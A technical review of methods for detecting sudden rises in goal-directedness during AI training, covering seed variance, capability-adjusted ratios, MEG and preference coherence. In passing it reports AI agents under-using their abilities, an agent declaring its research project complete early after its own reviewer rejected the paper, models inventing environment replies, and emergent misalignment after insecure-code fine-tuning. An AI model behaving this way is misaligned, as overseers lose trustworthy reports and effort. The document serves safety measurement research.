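*The Dip Test of Unimodality* (Hartigan and Hartigan, 1985) introduced the usual test for whether a set of values has more than one cluster. The researcher plots, for each score, the share of runs that score no higher. If there is one cluster, this curve steepens up to the cluster's peak and then flattens out. If there are two, it flattens across the gap between them and then steepens again. The dip is the largest vertical distance between this curve and the best-fitting curve for a single-peaked distribution. To get a *p*-value, the researcher compares the dip with those of random samples of the same size from a flat distribution, the single-peaked shape that is hardest to tell from two clusters.

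That comparison makes the test cautious. Freeman and Dale (2012), in *Assessing bimodality to detect the presence of a dual cognitive process*, tried it on simulated samples of 250 to 2,000 values. The test gave no false positives when there was one cluster, but missed over a third of the samples with two. It detected clusters of equal size only when they were about three standard deviations apart, and a cluster with only 10% of the values had to be about five away. Cheng and Hall (1998), in *Calibrating the excess mass and dip tests of modality*, developed a more sensitive version, which estimates how sharp the main peak is and uses a comparison distribution with a similar peak. They tried it on samples of 50 to 200 values.

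Few projects can repeat training even 50 times, and with so few runs the dip test can easily miss a small second cluster. When both clusters are very tight, the dip is half the share of runs in the smaller one, so if 7 of 63 runs formed the second cluster, the dip would be 0.056. *Dip Test Distributions, P-values, and other Explorations*, a guide to software for the test, gives an example with 63 values in which a slightly larger dip of 0.060 has *p* = 0.087. The test would therefore not reject a single cluster, even though a plot would show two. A non-significant result from only ten runs is very weak evidence against a second cluster.

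Each run also needs enough trials. With 20 trials per run, sampling noise alone spreads the estimates for runs with a true *q* of 0.60 by a standard deviation of 0.11, so the clusters at 0.60 and 0.90 are less than three standard deviations apart. With 200 trials, they are more than eight standard deviations apart.

With few runs, it is better to define the clusters in advance and count the runs in each. For the invented agent, a *q* below 0.70 could count as low and above 0.80 as high. If ten runs include both low and high values and none in between, the true share of intermediate runs is below 26% with 95% confidence. This suggests two clusters but does not establish them.

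### Why sampling seeds cannot replace training seeds

*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes claims about an artefact (one trained model) from claims about the procedure that produced it. Repeating an evaluation with different sampling seeds can support claims about the artefact. To support claims about the procedure, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues trained 25 copies of the language model BERT with different training seeds.

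The difference shows up in the standard error of the mean *q* at a given model size. With *R* runs and *n* independent trials per run, it is

√(*V*_runs / *R* + *V*_trials / (*Rn*))

where *V*_runs is the variance of *q* between runs and *V*_trials the average variance of single trials within a run. Only more runs can shrink the first term. At size 5 in the example, where half the runs end at 0.90, *V*_runs is 0.0225 and *V*_trials is 0.165. The table divides 10,000 trials in three ways.

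| Runs | Trials per run | Standard error of mean *q* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.150 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.048 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.016 |

A researcher with one run would calculate a standard error of at most 0.005 from its trials, which is about 30 times too small for a claim about the training procedure. With several runs, researchers can use the "Multi-Bootstrap" from Sellam and colleagues, which repeatedly samples runs and test questions randomly with replacement and recalculates the score each time. The spread of these scores reflects uncertainty from both the runs and the questions. Clusters among one model's answers are a separate issue because they concern how consistently that model behaves.

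### When there is only one large run

The developer of a large model can rarely afford to train it twice. One substitute is to train a set of smaller replicas with the same recipe, but small models can be a poor guide to how much large ones vary. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the predictions of models trained with different seeds. The predictions diverged early in training, then converged again late in training for larger models but never for smaller ones. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model also split into clusters on a mixture where the larger one did not. Smaller replicas may therefore overstate how much results depend on the seed. If they are below the minimum capacity, they may instead all fail, which would hide that dependence.

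Another option is to branch several runs from a saved checkpoint of the large run, each with its own data order. Differences between the branches reflect only the randomness after they separate. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a network on identical data in the same order. Changing a single weight in one copy early in training sent the two towards different solutions, but the same change made later did not. Pre-trained networks were far more stable than new ones, though this varied between tasks, and extra pre-training sometimes made language models less stable.

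Agreement among late branches is therefore not evidence that a new run would give the same result, but it can show when the outcome became settled. Suppose the invented agent's score jumps between checkpoints 5 and 6. If ten branches from checkpoint 3 split between 0.60 and 0.90, but all ten from checkpoint 5 reach 0.90, chance probably had most of its effect on the outcome between checkpoints 3 and 5, before the score jumped.

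Repeating only the fine-tuning takes even less compute, and it is the right design when the claim is about fine-tuning. Two seeds are usually too few. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, with two seeds each, and tested whether they became misaligned on unrelated prompts. Three models became misaligned with only one seed, and two did with both. Since those two had 235 and 671 billion parameters, they suggest a capacity threshold above 200 billion.

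The evidence for that threshold is weak. A base model with 671 billion parameters showed a significant effect with only one of its seeds. The classification also depends on a cutoff for statistical significance. With the first seed, alignment fell by 1.02 points on a ten-point scale in the 235-billion-parameter model and by 0.99 points in a 70-billion-parameter model, but only the larger drop counted as misalignment.

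The spread between seeds can differ greatly from one score to another, so it has to be measured on the score in question. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model three times. Accuracy varied by 7.7 percentage points, more than the effect of any change to the data or recipe in the study, while the language and length of the model's reasoning barely changed. This check overturned five conclusions that the researchers had already written down. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), one small model's harmfulness score after fine-tuning ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across five seeds, partly because randomness in its answers added to randomness in training.

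### Matching the claim to the design

| Design | Claim about goal-directedness it can support |
|---|---|
| Many samples from one checkpoint | This model has a *q* of about 0.90 on this task. |
| Many checkpoints from one run | *q* jumped within this interval in this run. |
| One run at each model size | These particular models differ in *q*. |
| Many full runs at one size | This share of runs becomes strongly goal-directed, and the runs do or do not form two clusters. |
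| Many full runs at several sizes | The share changes gradually with size, or two clusters appear abruptly at a certain size. |
| Smaller replicas | The same claims, for the smaller sizes only. |
| Branches from a checkpoint | The outcome was or was not settled by that checkpoint. |
| Repeated fine-tuning or partial reinitialisation | Luck in this later stage does or does not change *q*, given the same pre-trained model. |

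The claim in the second row is often the strongest that a single large run can support. It may be enough for a developer who only wants to know whether tests on an early checkpoint still apply to the finished model. A claim that models of a certain size become goal-directed requires repeated runs at that size and at the size below it.

None of these designs can reliably detect rare outcomes with a realistic number of training runs. Among 512 maze agents trained with different seeds, Ramanauskas and Şimşek found only one that was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A researcher would need to train about 1,500 agents to have a 95% chance of seeing an outcome that occurs once in 512 runs.

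## Separating goal-directedness from capability

A jump that recurs in every training run can still be a jump in capability rather than goal-directedness, as when the hypothetical agent only learned to recognise the right action. To rule this out, a researcher has to compare how well the agent did with an estimate of how well it could have done. Everitt and colleagues express this comparison as a ratio.

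### The ratio and its denominator

The formula is

GD = (actual return − random return) / (return at full use of capability − random return)

The return is the total reward on a task, such as the height of a tower in centimetres, and each term is an average over many runs. The random return is what an agent gets by choosing its actions uniformly at random. A GD of 0 means the agent did no better than chance, and a GD of 1 means it did as well as its abilities allowed. A negative GD means it did worse than chance, and a GD above 1 means the tester underestimated its abilities.

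The return a model would get if it fully used its capabilities is hard to determine because it can't be observed directly. To estimate it, Everitt and colleagues choose tasks that split into subtasks. They test the model on each subtask alone, then simulate an agent that does the whole task, performing each subtask as well as the model did.

Their Information Gathering task asks a model to build the tallest tower it can from two of the available blocks, whose heights it can learn only from noisy measurements. The only subtask is Height Estimation, in which the model measures a block as often as it likes and then states its height. The simulation has five steps:

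1. Pick a recorded run of Information Gathering at random, and note the true heights of its blocks and the height of the tower the model built.
2. For each block, draw one of the errors the model made in Height Estimation and add it to the true height.
3. Stack the two blocks that now seem tallest. Their true combined height is the return at full use of capability.
4. Stack two blocks at random. Their combined height is the random return.
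5. Repeat this 10,000 times and put the averages into the formula.

Suppose the blocks are 6.0, 8.0, 8.4 and 9.5 cm high and the errors drawn are +0.1, +0.3, −0.4 and 0, giving estimates of 6.1, 8.3, 8.0 and 9.5 cm. The simulated agent stacks the second and fourth blocks and gets 17.5 cm, although the best tower is 17.9 cm. The missing 0.4 cm counts as limited ability, so it does not lower the model's GD.

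### Four tasks and eight models

Everitt and colleagues used three other composite tasks. In Cognitive Effort, the model is given the block heights and has to divide all the blocks between two towers so that the shorter one is as tall as possible. Its subtasks are listing possible arrangements, calculating their heights and picking the best one. The simulated agent gets as many random arrangements as the model listed, calculates their heights with errors as large as the model's, and makes the model's usual mistakes in choosing between them.

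In Plan and Execute, the model also has to build the towers. Each action has a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and each reply from the environment has a 20% chance of including an irrelevant Wikipedia passage. The Combined Task hides the heights as well, so it requires measuring, planning and building.

The team tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They ran every task and subtask with three, four and five blocks, using 30 seeds for each number of blocks. The seeds varied the blocks and the models' answers, but not the training. The team also tried reasoning models, but those models often invented the environment's replies.

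No model was fully goal-directed on Information Gathering or the Combined Task, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash fell short by so little that it could be due to chance. Several models were fully goal-directed on Cognitive Effort. GPT-4 and GPT-4o illustrate how the ratio differs from a performance score. They were almost perfect at building a given arrangement when that was the whole task, but did no better than the other models on Plan and Execute, so they received lower GD scores than a less capable builder would get for the same result.

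Models often do worse in long conversations, so the team checked whether length, rather than low effort, explained why models measured less well in the larger tasks. In one conversation, they asked the Gemini models for each block's height in turn and then for the towers. The models generally did better this way than when they got the whole task at once, even though the conversation was at least as long. The main exception was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did worse in some of the longer conversations.

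Two further tests ranked the models in much the same order as the four main tasks. In one, a tower of up to 15 blocks falls partway through, and the model can give up or start again. The other counts the measurements a model takes in Height Estimation. The exceptions were the Gemini models in the first test and Gemini 1.5 Flash in the second.

The team also tried to change Gemini 2.0 Flash's motivation on the Information Gathering task by telling it either to "really go for it" or that its answer did not matter. Encouragement raised its performance and discouragement lowered it, especially with five blocks. Even when encouraged, the model performed well below what its subtask results predicted.

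### Unused ability in newer models

Later work has used the idea of unused ability more than the ratio itself. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, took questions that a model had answered correctly in all three attempts and put several into one prompt. Claude Opus 5's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell by about 7 percentage points when ten shared a prompt. Across the models and datasets, the reasoning per question shrank roughly in proportion to *k*^(−0.54), where *k* is the number of questions. With ten questions, each got less than a third of its usual reasoning, although the prompt set no limit and most responses filled less than a quarter of the available context.

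Agents with long deadlines can also leave resources unused. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two agents that each spent less than half of their API budget. One of them declared its project complete seven hours early, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected its paper again.

These failures may reflect a missing skill more than a lack of effort. Li and colleagues describe a failure to budget reasoning, and the study of research agents points to a poor sense of what an agent can do in a few hours. The ratio would count either failure as low goal-directedness, because the subtasks do not test whether a model can judge how much work a task needs. A researcher who regards that judgement as a capability should test it separately, for instance by asking the model how many measurements it takes to estimate a height to within 0.2 cm. Gemini 1.5 Pro would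 probably have passed such a test, since it wrote that it should measure each block several times, although it then did not do so.

Li and colleagues' results also suggest how a false jump could arise. All questions lost about the same share of their reasoning, but those that needed the most reasoning were the most likely to fail. If training gradually restored the reasoning per question, answers to a hard question could go from mostly wrong to mostly right over a short interval. The amount of reasoning, or the number of measurements, is therefore worth plotting alongside the return.

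*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests an agent's capabilities first, because consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability. It later judges the agent's actions against beliefs decoded from its activations.

### One jump, several causes

With four blocks, a random two-block tower averages 15 cm and the tallest possible one averages 17 cm. Suppose the invented agent performs Information Gathering, and its actual return rises from 15.4 to 16.8 cm between checkpoints 5 and 6. If its return at full use of capability is 17 cm at both checkpoints, GD rises from 0.4/2 = 0.2 to 1.8/2 = 0.9. The same rise in return could come from a large transition in goal-directedness or from another cause.

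| Change between checkpoints 5 and 6 | Actual return (cm) | Estimated return at full capability (cm) | GD |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent tries harder | 15.4 → 16.8 | 17 → 17 | 0.2 → 0.9 |
| The agent learns to combine subtasks | 15.4 → 16.8 | 17 → 17 | 0.2 → 0.9 |
| The agent gets worse at measuring alone | 15.4 → 15.4 | 17 → 15.5 | 0.2 → 0.8 |
| The agent gets better at measuring | 15.4 → 16.8 | 15.5 → 17 | 0.8 → 0.9 |
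| The agent tries harder on everything, including the subtasks | 15.4 → 16.8 | 15.5 → 17 | 0.8 → 0.9 |

Plotting the actual return and the estimated return at full capability as separate curves solves part of the problem. The curves would show that the agent that got worse at measuring alone did not change its behaviour on the main task, and that the agent whose GD rose only from 0.8 to 0.9 changed abruptly. But further tests are needed to distinguish extra effort from a new ability to combine subtasks, or better measuring from extra effort on everything.

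Even the direction in which the ratio changes can mislead. *When Capabilities Fail to Compose* (2026) tested audio models that had to use a background sound to find the right stretch of speech and then transcribe it. As the speech became louder relative to the background, two of the models transcribed it better in isolation but did worse on the combined task, because the background cue was harder to hear. The ratio would fall in such a case even if the models were equally goal-directed throughout. *When Capabilities Fail to Compose* therefore recommends measuring each stage separately.

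### Testing whether the agent can combine subtasks

The ratio assumes that the agent knows how the subtasks fit together. Everitt and colleagues checked this by reading the models' logs. The models almost always understood that they had to measure the blocks before comparing arrangements, but on three of the four tasks they needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best. A half-trained checkpoint may well lack this understanding.

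Training can also add the ability to combine skills without improving the skills themselves. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to update data structures, such as lists and search trees. One version practised single operations, such as inserting a number, and another practised tasks that combined many operations. Practising the longer tasks usually helped with both kinds of task, but practising single operations did not reliably help with the longer ones.

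The contrast was greatest on a task that required combining results from several branches of a calculation. All versions of the model were nearly perfect at the individual steps. On the full task, the version that had practised single steps soon fell to almost zero as the problems got longer, while the version that had practised whole tasks did much better. An evaluator who estimated capability from the individual steps would have used about the same denominator for every version and attributed the whole difference to goal-directedness. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites a similar result, in which models first learned two functions separately and reinforcement learning then helped them apply one to the output of the other.

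These studies show that the ability to combine skills can change while subtask scores stay flat, so the jump from 0.2 to 0.9 is ambiguous. The studies compare finished training runs, so they do not show that this ability appears suddenly.

The remedy is to add a combining test, in which the agent receives the results of all the subtasks and only has to complete the final step. For Information Gathering, the agent could receive four estimated heights and choose which two blocks to stack. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) similarly isolates a different part of long tasks by supplying the plan and the necessary facts, so that the model only has to carry out the steps.

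Suppose the invented agent picks the right two blocks in a fraction *c* of these trials and picks at random in the rest. If its height estimates are accurate, its return at full use of capability is 15 + 2*c* cm. If *c* rises from 0.2 to 0.9 between checkpoints 5 and 6, this return rises from 15.4 to 16.8 cm, which equals the actual return at both checkpoints. GD is then 1 at both, and the whole jump is in capability. If *c* was already 1 at checkpoint 5, the agent either made poor use of its abilities or did not realise that it had to measure first. The researcher can check the second possibility by adding the plan to the prompt without specifying how many measurements to take.

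A test of whether a model can combine steps should be short, so that low effort is unlikely to cause failure. The usual measure of this ability is the compositionality gap, which *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines as the share of examples on which a model gets both steps right separately but the combination wrong. In *AgentCoMa* (2025), whose problems combine a common-sense step with an arithmetic step, models solved 51% of the combined problems and the average gap was 29%. People without special expertise showed almost no gap. But a model that reasons less carefully on two-part questions would also produce a gap, so the gap alone can't distinguish inability from low effort.

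### When subtasks also take effort

Everitt and colleagues assume that a small subtask requires less goal-directedness than the full task. This is plausible, but their own design casts some doubt on it. They use Height Estimation to measure ability, but they also treat the number of measurements a model takes in it as an alternative measure of goal-directedness, because the model can stop at any time. A less goal-directed model may therefore estimate heights poorly even when that is the whole task, which would lower the denominator and raise GD.

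The last case in the table shows how this can produce a hidden jump. At checkpoint 5, the agent could build a 17 cm tower if it tried, but it puts so little effort into the subtasks that its results on them predict only 15.5 cm. Its true GD is 0.2 and its measured GD is 0.8. At checkpoint 6, it starts trying hard at everything. True GD jumps to 0.9, but measured GD rises only from 0.8 to 0.9.

The subtasks should therefore draw out the agent's best performance, as the "maximum performance" conditions did for people searching catalogues. A researcher can try several encouraging prompts on each subtask, keep the one that works best, and then measure ability with fresh samples. The researcher can also require a minimum number of measurements in the subtask, which shows how accurate the agent's estimates are when it can't choose to take fewer.

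Motivating and demotivating prompts can also help on the main task, but demotivating prompts are more reliable. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar et al., 2026) tested the effect of placing ten messages before more than 1,300 small tasks for five older models. The messages included offers of money, threats of punishment, encouragement and descriptions of the task as pointless. Discouraging messages reliably shortened answers and reduced effort and performance, as rated by another language model. Motivating messages had mixed effects that varied between models. When they helped, they usually raised effort more than the quality of the result.

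Suppose the researcher runs the main task with a neutral, an encouraging and a discouraging prompt at every checkpoint. With the neutral prompt, the return jumps from 15.4 to 16.8 cm. If the encouraged agent reached 16.6 cm at checkpoint 5, it must already have had most of the necessary ability, and the jump was mainly in effort. If encouragement made no difference at checkpoint 5, the agent may have lacked the ability, or the prompt may have failed to motivate it. If the discouraging prompt doesn't lower the return even after the jump, the task may require too little effort to measure goal-directedness.

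Asking models how motivated they are would not reliably separate goal-directedness from capability. Nahum and colleagues found that these reports were fairly stable and correlated with performance (about 0.33 for ratings given before the task). But when the models broke down their motivation into parts, "want" factors such as interest and value correlated at 0.66 with "able" factors such as mastery. A jump in reported motivation could therefore partly be a jump in confidence.

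### The ceiling

GD is of little use for comparing agents that already score close to 1. Thomas Kwa makes this objection in *GDM paper*, a short online comment on the Google DeepMind study. Kwa notes that Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 score over 95% and even GPT-4 scores over 70%. Telling whether later models are more goal-directed would require harder tests. Everitt and colleagues emphasise that no model reached the maximum on every task. Both readings fit the results, but Kwa's point matters more for detecting transitions, because a score of 0.95 leaves almost no room for a jump.

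The Information Gathering scores are high partly because measurement errors are small compared with the differences between blocks, so a single reading of each block usually identifies the taller ones. With four blocks, an agent that measures each block once and stacks the two with the highest readings builds a tower of about 16.8 cm on average. Taking five readings per block raises this only to about 16.95 cm. If the agent suddenly switched from one reading per block to five, it would do five times as much measuring, but its GD would rise only from about 0.9 to 1.

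One remedy is to plot the number of readings directly, and another is to make the measurements noisier. If the errors were five times as large, one reading per block would give only about 40% of the gain over chance that 25 readings would, so differences in effort would affect GD much more.

Values above 1 should stay in the plot, because capping the score at 1 would hide clear signs that the subtasks understate what the agent can do. For example, if the subtasks predict towers of 16 cm and the agent builds towers of 16.8 cm, GD is 1.8.

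### Missing runs and rival goals

Everitt and colleagues excluded runs that a model did not finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually around 100. Smaller models occasionally failed to finish and the others rarely did, so the exclusions probably had little effect on their comparison. They could have a much larger effect at early checkpoints. Suppose half of the invented agent's runs at checkpoint 5 never finish and the rest average 16.8 cm, while at checkpoint 6 all runs finish and have the same average. If the researcher excludes unfinished runs, GD is 0.9 at both checkpoints. If each unfinished run counts as a random tower of 15 cm, GD rises from 0.45 to 0.9.

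Neither treatment of unfinished runs is obviously right, since an agent may fail to finish because it is confused, has stopped trying, or keeps measuring. In the last case, exclusion removes the most persistent runs. The researcher should plot the share of finished runs as its own curve and report GD under both treatments, because a jump that appears under only one of them reflects a jump in the share of runs that finish.

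The ratio also covers only the goal in the prompt, so a rival goal such as brevity can affect it. If a developer removed a penalty for long answers between checkpoints 5 and 6, the agent might take more measurements and its GD for tall towers could jump. The agent would really be pursuing the tower harder, but this may be because it lost a rival goal, not because it pursues goals harder in general. Tasks whose best answer is short would help distinguish these two explanations, because losing the rival goal should make little difference there.

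*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* accepts that the method could in theory correct for ability, but argues that there is no objective way to decide how finely to specify a goal. For example, an agent that tries to build a tall tower in few steps may look half-hearted if the tester scores only height. Within an experiment, the tester can avoid this ambiguity by fixing one return in advance and using it at every checkpoint. This doesn't cover goals that nobody put in the prompt, which are central to worries about scheming. Kwa suspects that scheming would require a different kind of goal-directedness, closer to reasoning about means and ends.

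### Matching checkpoints on capability

A researcher can avoid relying on the denominator by comparing checkpoints with the same capabilities. If the invented agent scores equally well at measuring and combining at checkpoints 5 and 6, but builds much taller towers at checkpoint 6, better measuring or combining cannot explain the taller towers. Neighbouring checkpoints are the easiest to match, since capabilities have had little time to change.

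Li and colleagues matched on individual questions by using only those the model had answered correctly in all three attempts. Some questions pass this filter by luck. A question that a model gets right 80% of the time has a 51% chance of passing, so later accuracy on the selected questions would fall even if nothing else changed. To avoid mistaking this drop for an effect of the longer prompt, Li and colleagues remeasured accuracy on single questions with fresh runs. A researcher comparing two checkpoints should do the same at both.

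If measuring ability did change between checkpoints, the researcher could give both the true heights, but this would remove the need to measure, which is where the lack of effort was most visible. Adding noise to the better checkpoint's readings would equalise the accuracy of a single reading, but it would also give that checkpoint a stronger reason to take more readings. Selecting tasks on which both checkpoints are equally capable is therefore a cleaner way to match them than handicapping one, even if it leaves fewer tasks to compare.

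Easy tasks make matching simpler. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions so easy that ability should not limit the answers, and modelled propensity and capability as separate quantities instead of dividing one by the other. In their model, each question has a band of suitable propensity from *b*ₗ to *b*ᵤ, and the probability of success for a system with propensity θ is

*P* = *A* × σ(*a*(θ − *b*ₗ)) × σ(*a*(*b*ᵤ − θ))

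Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, *a* sets its steepness, and *A* scales the highest probability to 1. Success is likely inside the band and unlikely on either side. An agent can therefore fail from too much of a tendency as well as too little, which would fit an agent that keeps measuring a block until it runs out of steps.

θ is the quantity to plot when looking for transitions, because a steady rise in θ could make the success rate on one question climb steeply as θ enters the band and then fall as θ leaves it. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues estimate θ from about 250 questions per propensity. When they prompted models to show more or less of a tendency, the estimates correlated with the prompted level at 0.9 or higher for most combinations of model and propensity. They tested only four propensities, including risk aversion but not goal-directedness.

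*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* extends the method to 28 propensities, including several related to goal pursuit, such as conscientiousness, intrinsic motivation and the need for achievement. A second language model rated the questions without seeing their intended ranges. Its ratings matched the intended ranges exactly on 30.5% of questions and came within one level at both ends on 83.2%. This agreement is too imprecise to justify placing much weight on small changes in θ. The questions also ask a model to choose between written options, so they may measure how much effort it considers right rather than how much it makes.

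### When the denominator is too small

Suppose the invented agent's height estimates at an early checkpoint are little better than guesses, so its return at full use of capability is 15.2 cm and the denominator of GD is 0.2 cm. An error of 0.2 cm in the average actual return then shifts GD by 1.0, enough to make an agent that acts at random appear fully goal-directed. With a denominator of 2 cm, the same error shifts GD by only 0.1.

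The less precisely the researcher knows the actual return, the larger the denominator must be. If the other terms are exact, detecting a rise of 0.20 in GD between two checkpoints with 80% power requires a denominator about 20 times the standard error of the actual return, or 2 cm for a standard error of 0.1 cm. Uncertainty in the subtask results raises the requirement further and can even change the sign of a denominator close to zero.

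The problem is likely to be worst early in training, when subtask skills are weak. GD may swing wildly and then settle as the agent learns to measure, which could be mistaken for the onset of goal pursuit. Researchers should therefore set the minimum denominator before testing and leave GD blank at any checkpoint that falls below it, though they can still report the actual return and subtask scores there. Using more blocks also helps, since the gap between random and perfect towers grows from 1.25 cm with three blocks to 2 cm with four and 2.5 cm with five.

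## Using tests of behavioural coherence

Coherence is the degree to which a system's choices fit a single goal or ranking of outcomes. Researchers have tried to measure it by testing how well a goal predicts a system's actions, whether the system's stated preferences contradict each other, and whether it makes the same mistakes each time. Most of these scores need no access to a model's internals, which makes them attractive for testing commercial systems. Their weakness is that a more capable system often behaves in a more orderly way even if it pursues no goal more strongly than before.

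### Predicting actions from a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposed a score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It compares two predictions of an agent's actions, one that assumes the agent is optimising a given utility function (a rule that assigns a value to each outcome) and one that assumes it acts at random.

The hypothesis has to allow for imperfect agents. For every average utility that an agent could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the policy that achieves it while otherwise choosing as randomly as possible. In standard sequential decision problems, these policies differ only in a number β, which sets how strongly they favour better actions. A β of 0 means random choice, and an infinite β means always choosing the best action. The score is

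MEG = max over β of E[ Σ (ln *p*_β(action) − ln(1/*m*)) ]

where *p*_β(action) is the probability that the policy gives to the action the agent took, and *m* is the number of actions available. The sum covers all the agent's decisions, and E is the average over its behaviour. To find the best β, an algorithm compares the average utility of the agent with that of the policy, raises β if the agent does better, and lowers it if the agent does worse.

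In one example, a mouse has cheese to its left or right and moves towards it with probability 0.8. Random choice gives each move a log-probability of ln 0.5, or −0.69. The best-fitting policy also moves towards the cheese 80% of the time and gives the mouse's moves an average log-probability of −0.50. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

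The invented agent faces the same kind of choice, so its MEG per decision depends only on *q*.

| *q* | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEG | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.69 |

The score is continuous, but equal steps in *q* produce unequal steps in MEG. In the smooth series, the last rise (0.127) is more than eight times as large as the first (0.015). The jump series still stands out, with a single rise of 0.35. Near chance the curve is almost flat, so MEG rises little as goal pursuit begins to grow.

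MEG is a rescaled version of *q*, so it needs about as many samples to detect a given change. Small samples also inflate it, because the same trials determine the best β and test its predictions. Over 30 trials, an agent that chooses at random scores about 0.017 on average, which is nearly the true score of an agent with a *q* of 0.60. Researchers can avoid this by choosing β on half of the trials and scoring the other half, although this slightly understates the result.

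The score also doesn't distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it. A mouse that moves away from the cheese 80% of the time has a MEG of 0.19 too, because the utility function predicts its behaviour equally well. If training raised the invented agent's *q* from 0.10 to 0.90, its MEG would be 0.37 both before and after. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative for agents that do worse than chance, and researchers looking for transitions should do so.

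MEG adds up evidence over decisions, so its maximum grows with the number of decisions, from 0.69 for one two-way choice to 13.9 for twenty. An agent with a *q* of 0.60 scores 0.40 over twenty decisions, which is more than an agent with a *q* of 0.90 scores on one. A checkpoint that works for longer before stopping could therefore suddenly appear more goal-directed. Dividing the score by its maximum removes this effect.

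Changes in where the agent spends its time are harder to correct for. MacDermott and colleagues warn that two almost identical policies can receive very different scores if their first actions lead them to different parts of the environment. Suppose the invented agent starts by entering one of two rooms, and its *q* is 0.55 in the first room and 0.95 in the second. If its usual choice changes from the first room to the second between two checkpoints, its MEG per later decision jumps from 0.005 to 0.49, although its behaviour inside each room is unchanged. The researcher can prevent this false jump by starting the same number of runs in each room.

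### Choosing the goal to test

MacDermott and colleagues tested their algorithms on a small grid in which an agent must reach a goal square without falling off a cliff. When they made policies choose at random more often, MEG fell towards zero, as it should. They then enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four squares along each of two edges. MEG with respect to the true reward fell even though every policy was optimal, because reaching an easy goal is weak evidence of deliberate optimisation. Task difficulty must therefore stay the same at every checkpoint.

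If the tester does not know the goal, a second version of MEG searches a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts the agent's behaviour. In the same experiment, this version's score stayed high as the goal expanded to more squares. The optimal policies headed for the nearest goal squares, so their behaviour looked like the pursuit of a narrower goal.

Searching over goals can hide a jump, because an agent that abruptly switches goals may score equally high before and after. The researcher should therefore record which utility function fitted best as well as how well it fitted. If a neural network represents the utility function, the search may also fail to find the best fit. A sudden rise in the score could then mean only that the search went better at one checkpoint than at the previous one. The researcher can check for this by repeating the search from several random starting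 points.

The result also depends on which outcomes the tester chooses. An agent that always acts the same way in the same situation is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions if the class of utility functions is broad enough. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider it uninformative to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. The tester has to name outcomes in an environment and be able to run other policies there for comparison. The calculation may take too much compute for large environments, and the published tests are small.

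Xu and Rivera train a classifier instead of fitting a utility function to each agent. They generate some policies at random, and others by choosing a random reward function and finding a near-optimal policy for it. They define a policy's goal-directedness as the ratio of its probability under the second method to its probability under the first. If each method supplies half of the training examples, this ratio equals *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the classifier's probability that the policy came from the second method. A variant compares sparse rewards with ordinary ones.

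In random decision problems with ten states and four actions, the most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state. Policies with high scores stayed less often and reached more states. Xu and Rivera also fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from 2023, with a training signal on either every token, to represent ordinary rewards, or only a few random tokens, to represent sparse ones. A classifier trained on the models' internal activations correctly ranked them by the sparseness of the signal on a different set of mathematics problems. It had learned to recognise a type of training signal, which is quite different from recognising the pursuit of a goal.

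Like a pass mark, a classifier's probability can make a smooth change look sudden. Suppose an ideal classifier uses 100 decisions to judge whether an agent's *q* is 0.50 or 0.75. Each additional right action among the 100 triples the odds in favour of 0.75. If the agent in the smooth series takes 60 right actions at checkpoint 2 and 65 at checkpoint 3, the classifier's probability rises from 0.03 to 0.89. The logarithm of the odds is a better score to plot because it rises by 5.5 at every checkpoint.

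### Consistency of stated preferences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models' stated preferences are coherent. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked each model which state of the world it would prefer and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They repeated the questions with the options in both orders and recorded how often a model chose each outcome.

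They then fitted a utility function to these choices. In their model, each outcome *x* has a utility that varies around a mean μ(*x*) with variance σ²(*x*), and the probability of preferring *x* to *y* is

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Preferences count as coherent to the extent that the fitted utilities match the model's choices.

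The match improved with model size. Larger models were also more decisive and produced fewer preference cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. The probability of a cycle fell below 1% in the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge as models grow.

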